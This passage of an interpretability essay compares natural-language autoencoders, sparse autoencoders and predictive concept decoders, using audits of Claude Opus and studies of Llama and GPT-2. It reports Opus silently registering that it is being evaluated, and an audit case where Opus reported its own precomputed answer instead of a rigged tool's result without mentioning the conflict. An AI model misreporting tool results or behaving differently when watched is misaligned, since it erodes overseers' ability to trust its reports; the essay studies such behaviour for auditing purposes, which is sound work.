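| Evaluations instead of real use | More awareness | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% for Anthropic's own coding sessions |
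| Steering toward or against awareness of testing | More or less awareness | As expected on all six evaluations |
| More realistic prompts | Less awareness | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within noise |

On seven of the ten evaluations in the first row, Opus never mentioned a test in its own words, so the NLA detected something that a reader of the transcripts would have missed.

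According to Šekrst and Geld, these results show only that some state tracks the difference between evaluations and real use. A state that encodes artificial wording or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. Two details of the experiment make this reading more plausible:

- Both of the coding sessions that the NLA flagged were about designing evaluations. The measure evidently responds to testing as a topic as well as to any belief about being tested.
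- The steering vectors came from comparing a prompt that says the model is undergoing testing with a matched prompt that doesn't. Adding such a vector could put the topic of testing into the activation without making Opus believe anything.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because a transcript counts as aware if any one of its 50 explanations mentions a test. If one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, 4.9% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would count as aware. The developers say the measure is suited to comparisons, not to estimating how strongly the model believes something.

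Exam questions that real students paste into a chat would help separate the readings, because they are formatted like a benchmark but nobody is testing the model. If the NLA mentioned an AI evaluation as often for these as for benchmark questions, formatting would be the likely cause. Hidden goals are harder to check, because researchers know the right answer when they plant a goal in a test model but have no such answer for a production model. Šekrst and Geld are right that NLA claims are hardest to verify where auditors most want to use them, but the same is true of every other tool.

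### The same standard for sparse features

SAE training doesn't reward interpretability either. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the loss would be just as low if nobody could make sense of the directions, and people or models add the labels afterwards. A label gets a good score if it predicts when the feature is active, so it can score well even if it describes something merely correlated with the feature's real role.

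Interventions can test whether a description explains a state or only identifies it. Šekrst and Geld use a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5 as their benchmark. When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas becomes active before Haiku answers "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and activated one for California instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The label "Texas" implied a prediction about the output that the intervention could have proved wrong.

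Even this test is limited, because the features belonged to a replacement model that researchers had trained to imitate Haiku with parts people can inspect. Those parts may not correspond to anything in Haiku. But Haiku itself produced the answer "Sacramento", so a replacement that badly misrepresented it would probably have led to wrong predictions.

Features with convincing labels can have little effect on a model's answers. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 Small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". An SAE had fifteen features that each responded strongly to one name. Removing one of them lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 points, compared with an average preference of 3.73. With all fifteen removed, the model was still right on 98% of the prompts.

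More selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. If that figure comes from the fifteen features, its 95% interval runs from about −0.83 to −0.07, so the trend could be strong or almost absent. The fifteen features explained only 31% of the variance, which left the model plenty of other information to use. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features still responded to the right names, but removing them had much less effect. This is one study of a small model by an independent researcher, but it shows that a precise label can correctly describe when a feature is active without explaining much about what the model uses it for.

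SAEs and NLAs therefore both need outside tests. The test is simpler with an SAE, since a user can set one feature's strength to zero and look at the output. To test a sentence from an NLA, the user must edit it and run it through the reconstructor, and this may also change other parts of the vector.

### What parts add in the case of a misreported tool result

A sum of parts also lets researchers calculate how much each part contributed to an output. Let g be the gradient, which says how quickly the score of some output changes as one changes the activation. For small changes, the effect of an SAE reconstruction splits into one term per feature:

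g·ĥ = g·b + f₁(g·d₁) + f₂(g·d₂) + … + fₘ(g·dₘ)

A feature with a strength of 6 and a g·d of 0.5 contributes 6 × 0.5 = 3. Researchers can repeat the calculation for earlier features that feed into later ones and draw the result as an attribution graph, a rough diagram of the circuit behind one answer. An NLA explanation has no such terms, so nobody can calculate what a sentence in it contributed.

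Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used both methods on a case from the audit of Opus 4.6. A user gave Opus an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

The NLA explanations suggested that Opus had worked out 491 in advance and was using that answer instead of the tool's result. The attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active while Opus was still reading the problem. When it wrote the final answer, it drew on the tool's result, but more strongly on its earlier answer.

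The graph also showed where each number came from and how strongly it influenced the answer. It showed that Opus hadn't simply ignored the tool, since the 492 was competing with the 491. A text about a single activation can at most suggest this. But the NLA explanations mentioned deception at the token where Opus misreported the result, which features for the last digits of a number can't explain. The developers think Opus was registering the discrepancy and not planning to deceive, because deception wasn't mentioned earlier. That is a reasonable guess, but the graph doesn't test it.

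Šekrst and Geld note that graphs also take considerable human effort for each prompt, on top of training the parts. It makes sense to use the NLA for ideas about what to look for and build a graph only for the cases that matter.

### Answers that depend on a list of parts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, combine the two approaches by making a language model answer questions from a short list of parts. For each token, an encoder compares Llama-3.1-8B's activation a with 32,768 learned directions, keeps the 16 highest scores and turns them back into a vector:

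a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b)

A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with a small trained addition, receives a′ and a question about the model. It never receives the original activation, and the encoder never receives the question, so any information about the activation in the answer must have come through the listed concepts. A language model labels these concepts in the same way as SAE features.

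The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder on web text, where the decoder had to predict the next 16 tokens from the concepts active on the previous 16. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user.

| Test | Result with the list of 16 concepts |
|---|---|
| What Llama assumes about a user's age or gender, neither used in training | About as good as LatentQA, which gets the full activations |
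| Recognizing a harmful request disguised as a dream | 50%, with the other methods below 30% |
| Recognizing a harmful request in a more complicated disguise | Removing the list more than tripled success |
| Revealing that Llama used a secret hint | Worse than without the list |
| Naming a concept that the researchers had added to the activations | Much more often than LatentQA |

The list therefore lowers accuracy on some tasks, though more training data reduced the drop. When the researchers replaced the jointly trained encoder with an ordinary SAE, the answers on the first test were poor. But when they inspected the two lists directly, the SAE's labels matched the added concepts better. The parts most useful to a decoder may not be the most useful to a person.

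The main benefit is that a user can check a surprising answer from the decoder against the list of active concepts. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal contexts and responsibility.

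The same label begins with "tokens like '.'", so the concept may be active in many texts that have nothing to do with the law. The 48 cases would be stronger evidence alongside a count for harmless requests. The decoder can also add knowledge of its own, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, and a concern about liability would be easy to guess for a company's chatbot.

A second case is more convincing because an intervention on Llama itself supports the decoder's descriptions. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the decoder was asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts for dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Meng and colleagues found in 2024 that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the mistake.
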